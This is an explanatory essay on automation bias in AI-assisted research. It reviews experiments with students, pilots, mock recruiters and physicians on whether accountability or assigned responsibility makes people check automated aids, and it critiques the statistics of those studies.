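# Accountability and named responsibility as remedies for automation bias in AI-assisted research

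## What automation bias and accountability mean

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with an automated aid to rely on its output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. Psychologists studied it in aircraft cockpits long before chatbots existed. It now concerns scientists too, because many of them hand parts of a data analysis to AI systems. One proposed remedy is accountability. A named person has to answer for the result, in the hope that knowing this will make them check it. Whether this works depends a good deal on the kind of accountability.

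### One analysis, one signature

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether night work raises blood pressure. She gives an AI system the records of several thousand workers from two clinics. The system cleans the data, runs a regression (a statistical method that estimates how blood pressure differs between night and day workers of the same age, weight and so on) and drafts the paragraph that reports the result. She reads the paragraph, finds it sensible and signs for the analysis.

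One of the clinics typed 999 wherever a reading was missing. The system's code treats 999 as a blood pressure and gives no warning. If twenty of a thousand night workers have such an entry and the rest average 130, the group's average rises by about 17 points, a large, spurious effect. Sorting the column would have exposed the problem in seconds, but nothing prompted her to do so. She made an omission error, which means she missed a problem because the aid did not flag it.

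The system also wrongly advises her to delete 300 rows as duplicates because their patient numbers occur twice. Both clinics number their patients from 1, and the birth dates in the next column show that the rows belong to different people. She accepts the deletion. This is a commission error because she followed the aid's wrong advice when better evidence was available.

In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the bias through these two kinds of error. They traced both to the use of automated cues as a mental shortcut, or "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In an earlier study of a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75% of the pilots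 with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

Jovchevski and colleagues count a missed error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was present, and they exclude errors by people whose workload made checking unreasonable. Suppose the clinic had filled its gaps with a plausible 128 before sending the file. The researcher would then have had nothing that contradicted the analysis, and her mistake would have been an ordinary one. This matters for the remedy because expecting to answer for her work can at most make someone look at evidence she is able to reach.

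Why people take the shortcut is less settled. One account is that they are saving effort, and another is that they trust the machine too much, perhaps because they believe it judges better than they do. Jovchevski and colleagues use the two accounts to separate a weak form of the bias, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user knows of it and follows the machine anyway. Accountability seems better suited to correcting the weak form. A researcher who expects questions has a reason to consult the evidence, but if she sincerely believes that the system outperforms her, she may think deferring to it is the most defensible choice.

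Work on current AI gives some support to both accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The report concludes that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since early 2025, though the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It lists greater human accountability among the proposed remedies, but as one that researchers proposed for automation other than AI.

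Better systems will not necessarily eliminate automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a paper on software that warns clinicians about drug errors, notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase the bias, making users less able to catch the remaining failures.

### Accountability, responsibility and blame

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's decisions to others, with consequences. This expectation exists before anything goes wrong, whereas calls to "hold someone accountable" usually come afterwards and usually mean punishment. In *An accountability account*, Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) describe an audience that may evaluate what the person did and want an explanation, with rewards or sanctions depending on its judgment. The evaluation need not happen, as long as the person thinks it could. In *Structuring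 Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) ask "who must answer to whom for what", under what ground rules and with what consequences. A rule that doesn't specify to whom someone must answer is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour.

A person is responsible for a task or its outcome when it is their own duty, whether or not anyone will ask them to justify it. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, note that people can take on responsibility themselves, while accountability often comes from a law or an organisation. The researcher with the blood-pressure data may feel responsible for it because she takes pride in her work, even if no journal asks her to justify it. A department head who signs for a paper he has barely read is accountable for it, but may never have thought of the data as his job.

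Blame is a judgement that other people make after an error is discovered. Legal liability is exposure to damages or penalties that a court can impose. An author can face either one even if she never expected to be questioned. But they cannot have affected whether she looked at the column of 999s on her screen if she was not thinking about them at the time.

So what matters is felt accountability, meaning how answerable a person feels, rather than what a rule or instruction requires. Hall and colleagues credit the psychologist Philip Tetlock with the view that accountability is a state of mind rather than a state of affairs. Two authors can sign the same form while one imagines a hostile statistician going through the raw data and the other imagines no scrutiny.

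Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less responsible for a task because other people, or a machine, share it. Kupfer and colleagues say that people unconsciously delegate responsibility to co-workers, and they extend the idea to automated systems, arguing that someone who decides together with an AI system feels less responsible and puts in less thought. Cummings had raised a similar concern about military software in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warning that a computer that weakens its user's sense of moral agency could also erode accountability. In the blood-pressure study, the researcher assumes that the system would have flagged anything odd. If she had two co-authors, each of the three might assume that another had opened the file. Named responsibility is a rule that an identified person answers publicly for a piece of work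 or a stated part of it. It is meant to counter this diffusion, and the authorship rules of scientific journals are a familiar example.

### Why only some accountability should help

In 1999 Tetlock and his fellow psychologist Jennifer Lerner reviewed the experiments on accountability, and later work relies heavily on their distinctions. They considered whether a person learns before or after her decision that she will have to answer for it, whether she knows what her audience thinks, and whether the audience will judge how she reached the decision (process accountability) or whether it turned out right (outcome accountability).

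The theory behind the first two distinctions assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. If the researcher knows that her supervisor wants a positive finding, the easiest way to satisfy him is to deliver one, and she already has an AI draft that reports one. If she does not know what her audience wants, she has to imagine what a critic might object to, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. The state of the data is an obvious place for a critic to start. If she has already announced the result, she puts her effort into defending it.

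Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested these predictions with 325 people, who gave their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Half wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and half afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, where 1 means the writer saw only one side of the issue and 3 means the writer recognised at least two sides without connecting them.

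| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants' thinking was clearly more complex only when they didn't know their audience's views and wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position. After a commitment, accountable people thought in simpler terms than people who answered to nobody. When participants knew their audience's views, they shifted their opinions toward those views, but only if they wrote their thoughts first. On a seven-point scale where higher means more liberal, opinions averaged 5.48 for a liberal audience, 4.36 for a conservative one, and 4.80 with no audience.

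All the accountable participants learned, before they stated any opinion, that they would have to justify themselves. Whether they then criticised their own thinking or defended it depended on whether they had already taken a position, so telling people early that they will be accountable may not be enough. An author who knows from the first day that she will sign for the analysis can still end up defending the AI system's draft if she adopts its conclusion before examining it.

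It is unclear how much of this carries over to checking data. The participants gave opinions on political issues such as capital punishment, which involved seeing more than one side but not finding errors. Even the highest-scoring group averaged only about 2 on a scale that runs to 7.

Laboratory results mostly favour holding people accountable for their process rather than for outcomes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews the proposed reasons. People who answer for outcomes may become anxious and rigid in their thinking, and being told to be right doesn't show them how. People who answer for their process know that a defensible procedure will protect them, so they attend to it. But Patil and colleagues caution that most experimenters did not tell participants which procedures the evaluators would approve of. In a real organisation, people often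 know the approved procedure, and the easy course is to follow it whether or not it is any good. Tetlock and Mellers report a related worry that process accountability becomes bureaucratic ritual. If a researcher knows that the reviewer's checklist only has a box for "reviewed the AI output", she can tick it truthfully after reading one paragraph.

Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people respect their audience, do not know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* adds that the kind of bias also matters, since accountability reduces errors that come from neglecting some of the available cues. The weak form of automation bias fits that description well, which is probably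 the best theoretical reason to expect accountability to help at all.

*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* examined judgements of moral character and found no significant positive effect of either process or outcome accountability. According to the paper's discussion of this result, a convincing theory of why accountability should reduce bias is still elusive.

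### From a rule to a corrected error

For a rule about named responsibility to improve a scientific result, several things have to happen in order:

rule → felt accountability → verification → error found → error corrected

Li and Su (2026), in *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers*, propose a similar path for schools. In their model, teachers have to notice and interpret institutional rules before the rules can affect their choices. Clear rules then increase perceived accountability, which leads to responsible use, including verification. The model is theoretical, and they have not yet tested it.

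A remedy can fail at any step between the demand for accountability and the researcher's behavior. The researcher may click through the journal's declaration without taking it in, or may understand it but assume that nobody will ever ask about it. An experimenter's instructions can fail in the same way. The accountability demands that Mosier and colleagues placed on their pilots made no significant difference to performance.

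A researcher may feel answerable and still not check. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, students playing recruiters reported a stronger sense of responsibility but examined the applications no more closely, although students made accountable for accuracy in a flight simulator did verify more. A researcher may also do something that only resembles checking, such as asking the same AI system whether it is sure. Verification means comparing the system's output with independent evidence, and Li and Su write that repeated agreement within a conversation is not independent corroboration.

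She may open the right file and still miss the problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes "looking-but-not-seeing", in which participants had opened enough information to tell that the automation was wrong but still made the error. A researcher who does notice the 999s may decide that the system must have dealt with them somehow, which is the strong form of the bias, or may leave them alone because the deadline is tonight.

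The losses at each step compound. If, to use invented numbers, each of the four steps after the rule succeeds 80% of the time when the step before it has succeeded, the whole sequence ends in a correction about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The rule's effect is smaller than that, because some researchers would have sorted the column anyway, and their corrections can't be credited to the rule.

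## Students made accountable in a flight simulator

The main evidence that accountability can make people check an automated aid comes from experiments with undergraduates in a simple flight simulator. The psychologist Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran them in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier, Mark Burdick and others. An automated aid helped the students watch their instruments but occasionally failed. One experiment compared students' errors with and without the aid. Others tested whether students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their performance.

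### The simulator and its imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a screen divided into quarters. A target circle drifted around the top right, and the student used a joystick to keep the symbol of her own aircraft on it. This task was continuous and took the most steady attention. A pink square crossed a map in the bottom right. Whenever it touched a red or blue triangle marking a waypoint on the route, she had to press the button of that colour, as if radioing her position to a control tower. The bottom left held four gauges. When one moved into its red zone, she had to press its button, or a single reset button if three went red together. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not she had responded, so she could not catch up later.

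The aid occupied the top left. When an event needed a response, a message appeared there with the recommended action.

After two practice runs, each student flew eight trials of 8 minutes 20 seconds, with 100 events in all, about one every 40 seconds. The aid's message was correct for 88 events. For six others, it displayed nothing even though the gauges or the map showed that a response was needed, and a student who did not respond made an omission error. For the remaining six, it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and a student who followed the instruction made a commission error.

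The experimenters warned students who had the aid that it could miss events and give faulty information, and told them that the gauges and the map were 100% accurate. So if the aid and a gauge disagreed, students knew the gauge was right, and they could check it with one glance at another part of the same screen. The column of 999s in the blood-pressure file is similar because the evidence is easy to reach and conclusive once someone looks at it.

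### Errors with the aid and without it

Eighty students took part in the baseline experiment for course credit. Half had the aid, and the other half faced the same events with only the instruments.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Misses among the 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
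| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. General carelessness can't explain the gap, because both groups steered the same aircraft and watched the same gauges.

Skitka's discussion of the results gives the aided students 65% accuracy on the six unannounced events, but their 2.44 misses imply 59%. The number of misses is almost certainly right. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), a trade-press account of the published study, also gives miss rates of 41% and 3%. Skitka's own totals support it too, since 83.03 correct responses to ordinary events, 3.56 to unannounced ones and 2.08 to misleading ones add up to exactly 88.67. The 65% was probably taken by mistake from the commission errors, where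 3.92 out of 6 is 65%.

The commission errors are harder to excuse than the omissions. A student who is busy steering can miss a gauge when nothing alerts her to it, but in the commission errors a message drew her attention to a particular gauge or waypoint, and she pressed the button anyway. Only one of the 39 students in this analysis resisted all six wrong instructions, and nine followed all six.

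Over all 100 events, students still did better with the aid than without it, because the aid was right most of the time and unaided students got only about 82% of the ordinary events right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) report in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, the published version of the study, that unaided participants outperformed aided ones on a monitoring task, but that result applies to the events on which the aid failed.

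A student would have scored almost 95 if she had matched the aided group on ordinary events, noticed unannounced events as often as the unaided group and ignored every wrong instruction. Removing automation bias through more checking would therefore have added about six correct responses in a hundred, a useful improvement but smaller than the error rates of 41% and 65% might suggest.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were appropriate, when the true figure for both was 94%. Yet they followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions. Students who gave higher estimates of how often the instructions were wrong made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), but the direction of causation is unclear. Distrust may have led students to check the aid, or students who checked it may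 have noticed more of its errors.

It is also not obvious that students with the aid were saving effort by watching the gauges less. They steered no better than students without it, and they rated the session as equally difficult and their own effort as equally great.

Skitka gave Aviation Today several possible explanations. People like shortcuts, and relying on a first impression is an easy one. They also put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing, and feel less responsible for it, even if the "colleague" is a computer. Skitka's data fit this last idea, because students who felt they could off-load responsibility to the aid made more errors. People also tend to obey authorities, and many regard the computer as smarter than they are. A demand for accountability could plausibly counter the shortcuts and the loafing. It is less clear that it would counter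 obedience, because an obedient person may consider "the computer told me to" a good justification.

Warnings alone had not been enough to prevent errors, since every student with the aid had received one. In a later experiment on crews, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce their errors. If accountability helps, it must do so by giving people a reason to act on what they already know.

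### What students had to answer for

Early in the project, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) ran the first test of accountability as a remedy for automation bias, using a simulated cockpit and participants from two populations (*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*). Participants who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show the bias.

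People who perceive themselves as more accountable may make fewer errors for different reasons. An instruction may have made them feel accountable and so reduced their errors, in which case the remedy worked. Or they may be conscientious people who feel more answerable and check more, whatever an experimenter tells them. An experimenter can separate these possibilities by assigning people at random to different instructions and comparing the groups, but not by comparing people by how accountable they feel.

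Skitka, Mosier and Burdick returned to the question in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), the study that later researchers usually cite. They made students accountable for particular aspects of their work in the simulator. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Those who answered for accuracy also verified the aid's output more, so the improvement does not seem due to luck or general enthusiasm. The instruction led to checking and the checking prevented errors, which is about as complete a success as the experimental literature offers.

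Skitka and her co-authors attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, as the students relied on the aid to alert them and stopped scanning the gauges. They concluded that commission errors occurred because some students did not take the contrary information into account and some believed that the aid's judgement was better than their own.

A student who expects to explain her errors has a reason to keep scanning the gauges and to check them before she obeys a message from the aid. Accountability should do less against the strong form of the bias, in which she sees that the gauge disagrees and sides with the aid anyway. In this simulator, though, that choice would have been hard to justify, because the experimenters had told her in advance that the gauge was always right. Someone who trusts an AI system over her own reading of a data file can justify the choice much more easily.

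It probably also mattered what the students were accountable for. Overall performance and decision accuracy both cover the events on which the aid could fail, but steering does not. A student accountable only for her steering would have had good reason to watch the drifting circle instead of the gauges. Accountability for speed would be even worse, because the fastest response to a message is to obey it. By the same reasoning, making a researcher accountable to her supervisor for finishing by Friday discourages her from opening the file.

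Wilkins (2019) points out in a master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, that in the earlier studies the researcher posed as an authority figure and was present during the session. People comply more readily with authorities, so some of the extra checking may have come from the researcher's presence rather than from expecting to justify themselves. Few people who analyse data at work have such a person in the room.

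### A less reliable aid and a cooperative partner

Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. The second, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat identification task instead of a flying task. It was a visual search in which real-life mistakes could mean firing on one's own side or overlooking an enemy. The students had a decision aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the 60% aid made more identification errors than those with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

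This fits the flight-simulator result. If accountable people check more, they catch more of the aid's mistakes, so its quality should matter less to them. But this is weaker evidence than it may look, because two groups can perform equally if the worse one improves or if the better one declines. The groups were also small. If the 52 students were split evenly across two levels of reliability and two of accountability, each group had only 13, and a real difference could easily go undetected.

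The aid was also unusually bad. Users of an aid that is wrong in 40% of cases have frequent reminders to be careful, and those who start checking soon find errors. By comparison, the aid in Skitka's simulator failed on 12 events in 100. The harder case is an AI system that handles dozens of analyses correctly before it mistakes a 999 for a blood pressure reading, because by then the accountable person has done many checks that found nothing.

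Wilkins wanted to know whether accountability would still work without an authority figure, and with a different kind of machine. The human and a computer agent worked side by side, each running a simulated hospital, whereas in the earlier studies the human supervised an aid. Treating one type of patient took a doctor, a nurse and 45 seconds, and treating the other took a surgeon, a nurse and 60 seconds. Each treated patient earned that hospital a point. The player could lend staff to the agent, which was programmed to share about as generously as the player did. Every four minutes the rush of patients switched from one hospital to the other, so lending at the right moment could help both.

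Forty-one people from a university subject pool learned the game from a slide presentation. Half of them also read on a slide that a subject-matter expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. The researcher told the other half that no data were being collected because of a hard-drive fault, and left an unplugged drive beside the computer to make the story convincing. The researcher also posed as an uninformed assistant to avoid acting as an authority. Everyone then played for 16 minutes. A recording failure removed one participant, leaving 20 in each group.

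| Average per participant | Expected an interview | Believed no data were collected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Player's own score | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Agent's score | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Combined score | 137.55 | 135.8 |
| Felt prepared to justify decisions (7-point scale) | 5.55 | 5.95 |

People who expected an interview lent about 50% more staff than those who did not. This improved their agent partner's score but lowered their own, and the small gain in the combined score could easily have been due to chance. Wilkins interprets the result as greater engagement with the whole system and a willingness to put the agent's needs first. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, add that the accountable participants took longer to decide. Their article and the thesis appear to describe the same 40 people, so they count as one test.

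The difference in lending is probably real. Wilkins tested eleven measures separately, which raises the odds of a chance result, but the lending result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The lower player scores and higher agent scores are to be expected when a player gives staff away, so they are not really separate findings.

What the difference means for automation bias is less clear, because the agent gave no advice and the players therefore had nothing to verify and no wrong recommendation to resist. The slower decisions suggest more thought, but the joint result was no better. One possible explanation is that the players guessed what an interviewer would like to hear. "I helped my partner when it was busy" is an easy strategy to defend, whether or not it treats more patients. If so, this is the same tendency that Tetlock and colleagues observed when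 people shifted their political opinions toward their audience's, except that here the players had to guess what the audience preferred.

The comparison group is a problem too. Its members believed that a broken drive had wiped out the purpose of the session, which is different from ordinary unaccountability. The experiment therefore compares expecting an interview with believing that nothing counts, and most real work lies somewhere between the two. This group still earned the higher scores for its own hospital. Wilkins suspects that the game was motivating in itself, with the scores visible on the screen throughout.

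Wilkins had found no existing measure of accountability and meant the question about feeling prepared to show whether the slide had worked. The accountable group scored slightly lower, but the difference was not significant. Wilkins suggests that the prospect of an interview may have lowered that group's confidence, or that the others felt secure because no record could contradict them. Both explanations are plausible, and both imply that the question measured confidence more than accountability, since a student can feel extremely answerable and badly prepared. The experiment therefore shows that one line on a slide changed behaviour, but it cannot show that felt accountability was the reason.

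### From the gauges to a data file

The flight-simulator experiments are reasonable evidence that accountability can increase checking and reduce errors. The combat task adds some support, but the hospital game adds little evidence about errors. How much a journal or university can expect from accountability depends on how closely its researchers' situation resembles the students'.

The most important difference is that Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and they knew it. Some errors in AI-assisted analysis can also be caught with a reliable check. Sorting a column exposes the 999s, and comparing birth dates shows that two rows belong to different patients. But suppose the AI system adjusts the blood-pressure comparison for body weight. If night work itself makes people gain weight, this adjustment may hide part of the effect the researcher is looking for, and she can't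 discover that from any reading on her screen. She has to reason about causes, perhaps ask a colleague, and may still be unsure. Feeling accountable would give her a motive to do all this, but we can't tell from the simulator experiments whether the motive is enough, because motive was nearly all those students lacked.

Glancing at a gauge also takes only about a second, whereas rerunning someone else's data cleaning can take days. An instruction strong enough to prompt the glance probably won't always be strong enough to prompt the days of work. However, time pressure should make checking harder in the simulator than in an office. The students had only ten seconds to catch a gauge event while steering with one hand, whereas a researcher can usually come back to a file the next day.

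The trials in the baseline experiment lasted only a little over an hour, and Wilkins's whole session took about 45 minutes. In 2019, Wilkins knew of no research on how long the effect of accountability lasts and thought people might need frequent reminders. The duration of the effect matters for a rule that someone agrees to when she submits a paper or joins a three-year project. The interview in the hospital game was also only minutes away and was supposed to happen to everyone in the group, whereas an author may reasonably expect that nobody will ever ask her about a particular row of data.

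Finally, the participants were students earning course credit, with no professional habits to fall back on, no reputation at stake and only a few minutes' training on the instruments. They might respond more strongly to an experimenter's instruction than professionals would, or less strongly, because professionals have more to lose. In the same research group's experiment on airline pilots, the accountability demands that Mosier and colleagues placed on the pilots did not significantly affect their performance. This result does not support the second possibility, but the experiment included no students, so it cannot settle the question.

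## Pilots and recruiters told that they were responsible

In the flight simulator, students who had to answer for their accuracy checked the aid more. Similar instructions failed in two other experiments, one with airline pilots and one with people, mostly students, who selected job applicants. Both experiments also asked participants how accountable or responsible they felt, which helps show where the instructions failed.

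### Pilots and the missing signs of fire

Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which pilots can get almost everything they need from electronic displays without looking out of the window. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. The experimenters varied whether they held the pilots accountable, but this made no significant difference to performance.

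They then regrouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation. Those who felt more accountable were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and they made fewer errors. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, took this to suggest that accountability encourages a more analytical way of working. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because nobody had assigned the pilots to feel accountable.

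This pattern could arise even if feeling accountable had no effect on how often pilots check the automation. Suppose that 20 of 40 pilots are careful by habit and check eight times out of ten, while the other 20 check four times out of ten. Careful people are also more likely to feel accountable, so 15 of the careful pilots report the feeling and only five of the others do. The pilots who feel accountable then average seven checks out of ten and the rest average five, but an instruction that made all 40 feel accountable would not increase checking.

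The influence could also run the other way, since a pilot who has just checked everything has good reason to say she takes responsibility for her flying. And the experimenters made this comparison after the experimental one had shown no effect. Researchers can divide a group by its answers in many ways, and a few of those divisions will look significant by chance.

The pilots' own accounts of their flights were not reliable either. Some who had shut down an engine because of an apparent fire remembered several confirming indications that had never appeared. Mosier calls this phantom memory and thinks experience may contribute to it, because an experienced pilot tends to see what she expects to see. This is a problem for anyone who wants to improve decisions by demanding justifications, because these pilots could have given an interviewer a sincere, sensible and false account. Without a recording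 of the flight, the interviewer would probably have accepted it. Similarly, a researcher who is asked a year later whether she looked through the blood-pressure column may sincerely remember doing so even if she didn't.

The instruction may have failed because a sense of accountability built up over years of flying doesn't respond to a briefing before a simulated flight. Airline pilots already answer to an employer and a licensing authority, but they can't all have felt as accountable as possible, because some did not report the feeling, and those pilots made more errors. The instruction could therefore have made some pilots feel more accountable, but it seems not to have done so, or not strongly enough to show.

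### Recruiters and a faulty dashboard

The study of pilots doesn't show whether the instruction failed to make them feel accountable, or whether they felt accountable but still didn't check. Kupfer and colleagues tried to measure both whether people felt accountable and whether they checked. Their 93 participants were 23 years old on average, and nine in ten were full-time students, mostly of psychology. Only ten had any experience of personnel work. Each played a personnel professional filling two jobs, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that showed ratings of the applicants' suitability.

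The experimenters planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated another because it had not recognised the academic title "Magister". The errors were not visible on the front page, so participants had to click through to detail pages on the applicants' education, abilities and personality. A third level held transcripts of each applicant's conversation with a chatbot. Software recorded participants' time, clicks and page visits.

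All participants read a description of the dashboard, and one group read nothing else. A second group also read that an AI had produced the ratings, that such systems might make errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The third group read about Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. They read that they were therefore obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

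So the experimenters told both the second and the third group to verify. The main difference was the reason they gave, which was the machine's fallibility for one group and a legal duty for the other.

| Average per participant | Basic description | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they checked because the GDPR made them feel responsible (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
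| Detail pages visited, first job | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Detail pages visited, second job | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Seconds on detail pages, first job | 47.7 | 73.8 | 54.5 |
| Seconds on detail pages, second job | 44.3 | 60.5 | 48.1 |
| Correct applicants out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct applicants out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

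People who had read that they were responsible visited about two more detail pages for each job than people with the basic description, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and they did not choose better applicants. People who had read the warning visited almost twice as many detail pages, and the difference was significant for the first job. For the second job, they significantly increased only their checking of the chatbot transcripts, on which they spent 32 seconds compared with 15. The evidence of the planted errors was in the background pages, so some of this extra checking was in the wrong place.

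On the main background pages for the first job, the warned group spent an average of 121 seconds and the group with the basic description spent 234. On its own, a gap that large would be statistically significant, but Kupfer and colleagues report no significant differences in time for that job, so the 121 may be a misprint.

The warning did not lead to significantly better choices either, although the people who read it rated their own decisions significantly higher. Across all participants, those who used the background and detail pages more chose better applicants (correlations between 0.28 and 0.49). If that relationship were causal, the warned group should have gained about a quarter of an applicant from the seven additional pages it used for the first job. It actually gained 0.29 of an applicant on the first job and lost 0.07 on the second, but the experiment was too small to distinguish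 any of these numbers from zero.

Scores also had little room to improve. Someone who chose at random would get 2.5 of the five right on average, and people with the basic description already got more than four. Kupfer and colleagues concede that the task was rather simple. Any instruction was therefore unlikely to have a clear effect on the number of correct applicants, so the records of what people opened are the better evidence.

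### Too few people, or too weak a demand

Even those records come from small groups. Kupfer and colleagues calculated that 90 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, 0.4 standard deviations, four times out of five. That is too optimistic for a comparison between two groups of about 30, where the chance of detecting such an effect is roughly one in three. Reaching four in five would take about 100 people in each group. (On the scale that statisticians use to compare several groups at once, 0.4 is a large effect, which may be where the number came from.)

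For the first job, the 95% confidence interval for the responsibility instruction's effect on the average number of detail pages runs from a reduction of 3.9 to an increase of 8.2. The average without any instruction was only 8.3, so the experiment can't rule out that the instruction nearly doubled this kind of checking. It also doesn't show that a warning works better than responsibility. The difference between those two groups in detail pages isn't significant for either job, though the difference in time spent on transcripts during the second job is clearer. The warning has some support from elsewhere, since Skitka found that training people about the kinds of error they tend to make with an aid reduced commission errors.

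Kupfer and colleagues also removed four participants who had been unusually quick on both jobs. This is a common precaution against people who don't take an experiment seriously. But people who rush through a recommendation are also the ones who most need an instruction about responsibility to slow them down.

The evidence that the instruction made people feel responsible is weaker than the gap between 3.50 and 2.64 suggests. Participants rated their agreement with a single statement, that they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they felt responsible for the selection due to the GDPR. Only one group had read about the GDPR, so a student in another group who felt entirely responsible for choosing the right person, but for no legal reason, would have had to disagree. The statement also includes a claim to have checked, and the responsible group agreed with it more than the others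 did, although the software recorded no significant increase in their checking. They may have felt more responsible, or may only have learned how a responsible person would answer.

Kupfer and colleagues suspect that all participants felt responsible to some degree, because people in experiments expect to be evaluated. Telling them they were responsible would then add little, and a question about the GDPR would not detect the responsibility they already felt. This is plausible, but Skitka's students were also in an experiment, and the instruction did change their behaviour, so something else must also have differed between the studies.

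The weak demand for justification is a plausible explanation. The recruiters read in a single sentence, at the end of a paragraph about data protection, that they would be asked about their reasoning. The instructions didn't identify who would read their answers or include any consequence for answering badly, and were mostly about the recruiters' duty. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that holding people responsible for an outcome works less well than holding them responsible for a process, although the recruiters were told to expect questions about their reasoning, which is closer to process.

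So the small sample and the weak demand are the two most convincing explanations. The second offers only limited reassurance, because the demand on a researcher who submits a paper is usually weak too. She reads a paragraph that cites a rule, assigns her a duty and leaves open whether anyone will ever ask about it. This is much closer to the text the recruiters read than to an experimenter in the same room.

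### Doctors who disagreed with an AI

Professionals may already feel accountable, but that can't explain the results from students who played recruiters, because students have no professional sense of accountability. It may still matter for other groups. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies of AI advice and none in four others, all of which had tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Amazon's online task marketplace, who often judged matters they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

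Professionals with a real stake may therefore already check more, so telling them that they are responsible would add less. But the experts also knew more about their tasks, and many of the studies that found the bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder. The comparison can't separate the effect of having a stake from the effects of knowledge and task difficulty. Professionals also made errors, since some pilots remembered a fire that had not shown on their instruments.

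*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports a better test, which randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to different statements about who was responsible. The analysis covered 96 doctors, 24 in each of four groups. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national medical licensing examination. After giving a first diagnosis, the doctor saw the diagnosis and reasoning of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and could revise if the two diagnoses differed.

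Three of the groups acknowledged a statement about responsibility before starting, and the fourth was a control. One statement gave the doctor full responsibility, and another divided it equally between the doctor and the AI's developers. In the third group, called "dynamic", the system reminded doctors of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

| Statement about responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
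|---|---|
| None (control) | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
| Reminder at disagreements | 71.7% |

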